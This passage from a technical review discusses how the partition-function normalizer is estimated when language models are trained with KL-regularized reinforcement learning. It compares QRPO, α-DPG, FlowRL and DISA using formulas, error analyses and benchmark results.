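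Knowing the normalizer does not prevent likelihood displacement either. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.770, the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. At β = 0.01 and below, the threshold is higher, so both lost probability. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where the threshold is 0.998 and training lowers the probability of almost every response in the data. Matrenok and colleagues found that models trained with such small values improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply, and they advise against using them for models that must perform many tasks.

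They suggest training for several rounds at a larger β instead, using the latest policy as the reference for each new round. For a fixed reward, N rounds at β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N. But changing the reference changes QRPO's quantile reward, so this equivalence does not hold exactly for QRPO. Once nearly all responses beat the old reference, quantiles stop distinguishing between them, and updating the reference fixes this.

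### Pass/fail rewards

If a checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, there is no tail to miss. Let p be the share of reference responses that pass. Then

Z(x) = p exp(1/β) + 1 − p,

and the relative variance of one draw stays below (1 − p)/p however small β is. A developer only needs enough samples to estimate a pass rate.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, study the limit in which β goes to zero. The optimal policy then never gives a wrong answer, and its correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. The normalizer of this filtered distribution is p. Their method, α-DPG, trains a policy to approximate the distribution, and its parameter α controls the trade-off between variety and accuracy on the first attempt.

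They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. By default, α-DPG estimates p from the four proofs that the current policy writes for each problem during training, corrected for the difference between that policy and the reference model. In an ablation, they instead estimated p in advance from 128 proofs by the reference model. The larger sample gave no clear advantage.

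This is consistent with the calculation for QRPO. The training set contained only problems known to be solvable, and the reference model's attempts at the test problems succeeded 55.3% of the time. For a problem with that pass rate, four reference samples give a typical error of 45% and 128 give 8%, both far smaller than the error for normal rewards at β = 0.1.

α-DPG is also insensitive to the errors that remain. Before clipping, it scores each response as

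( π_ref(y|x) v(x,y) / [p π_θ(y|x)] )^(1−α) − 1,

where v is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the average score of the other responses to the problem. A wrong value of p multiplies all of these differences by the same factor. It changes the size of the update for that problem but not its direction, whereas a wrong V(x) in QRPO's kind of loss can reverse the direction. If all four proofs fail, the estimate of p is useless, but then all four scores are equal and the problem contributes no update.

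The result may not extend to hard problems. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 128 samples will contain no solution 88% of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues set a floor of 0.0001 on p to protect against estimates near zero, and they cap the scores at 10.

### Learning the normalizer during training or before it

FlowRL, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns the normalizer and the policy together. It aims to keep probability spread over many correct solutions instead of concentrating it on one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, describe its loss, which in the notation used here is

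[ log Z_φ(x) + log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ]²,

where Z_φ is a network that predicts the normalizer from the prompt. Apart from a constant factor, this is DRO's loss. The main differences are that FlowRL trains on fresh responses from the policy, and that it rescales the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues object that errors in Z_φ pass directly into the policy's updates, and that a high loss does not reveal whether the policy or the normalizer is at fault. Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, their method estimates it beforehand. DISA has three stages:

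1. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, writes eight responses to each prompt. A smaller model rarely solves the hard problems, so its own responses would miss most of what contributes to Z.
2. DISA averages [π_ref(y|x)/p_T(y|x)] exp(r(x,y)/β) over the eight responses, where p_T is the larger model's probability. This technique, importance sampling, corrects for the fact that the responses did not come from π_ref. A small network then learns to predict the logarithm of the result from the prompt.
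3. Reinforcement learning uses FlowRL's loss with the small network frozen.

The importance-sampling estimate of Z is correct on average for any number of samples N, but its logarithm is too low on average. When N is large, this bias is about the relative variance of one draw divided by 2N. Wang and colleagues prove that if the frozen value is exact, π* is the only policy that minimizes the loss. If the frozen value has a root-mean-square error of σ, the loss changes by at most σ² + 2σ√L, where L is the loss with the exact normalizer.

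They also prove that when the responses come from the current policy, an error that depends only on the prompt leaves π* a stationary point, though another policy may have a lower loss. In their example, two responses have optimal probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate of log Z is too low by 2. The optimal policy has a loss of 4, while a policy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 3.63. If the training code treats the sampled responses as fixed when it computes gradients, the error has no average effect on the update at any policy, as with DRO on fresh responses, and only adds noise.

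DISA and FlowRL performed about equally well. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| FlowRL | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| DISA | 33.5 | 65.5 |

DISA leads FlowRL by 0.3 points with one model and 0.7 with the other. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues report an average of 61.3 for DISA with Qwen3-4B-Base, which would put it behind both FlowRL and GSPO. Freezing the normalizer therefore does no clear harm, but there is little evidence it improves accuracy. DISA did better on variety. A language model rated the range of strategies in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions at 3.72 out of 5 after DISA, 3.40 after FlowRL and about 3.0 after GRPO or GSPO.

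The choice of proposal model mattered far more. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the first-stage responses, DISA's average with Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 65.5 to 37.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier estimates of Z. However, the small network predicted held-out estimates with a mean squared error of about 0.005 under both proposals. No network can predict random noise, so the estimates cannot have been very noisy unless the group rescaled them before fitting. They may instead have been consistently too low, like the ten-sample estimates for normal rewards. The low prediction error would not reveal this, because a network can fit consistently low estimates well. The group's check that eight samples suffice would not detect it either, because it compared them with 32 samples from the same proposal.

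Rescaled rewards are another source of error. A correct answer has a rescaled reward of 1 when half the group is correct, but 0.33 when 90% is correct. As the policy improves, the rescaled rewards change, and the frozen normalizer no longer matches them. Wang and colleagues treat this as part of the estimation error.

DISA's results at different penalty strengths β fit the general pattern for estimating Z. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 30.9% of programming problems on the first attempt at β = 0.1, 31.8% at its default of β = 0.067, and 13.75% at β = 0.05. A smaller β gives more weight to the few responses with the largest importance weights, and eight samples are then too few for a reliable average.
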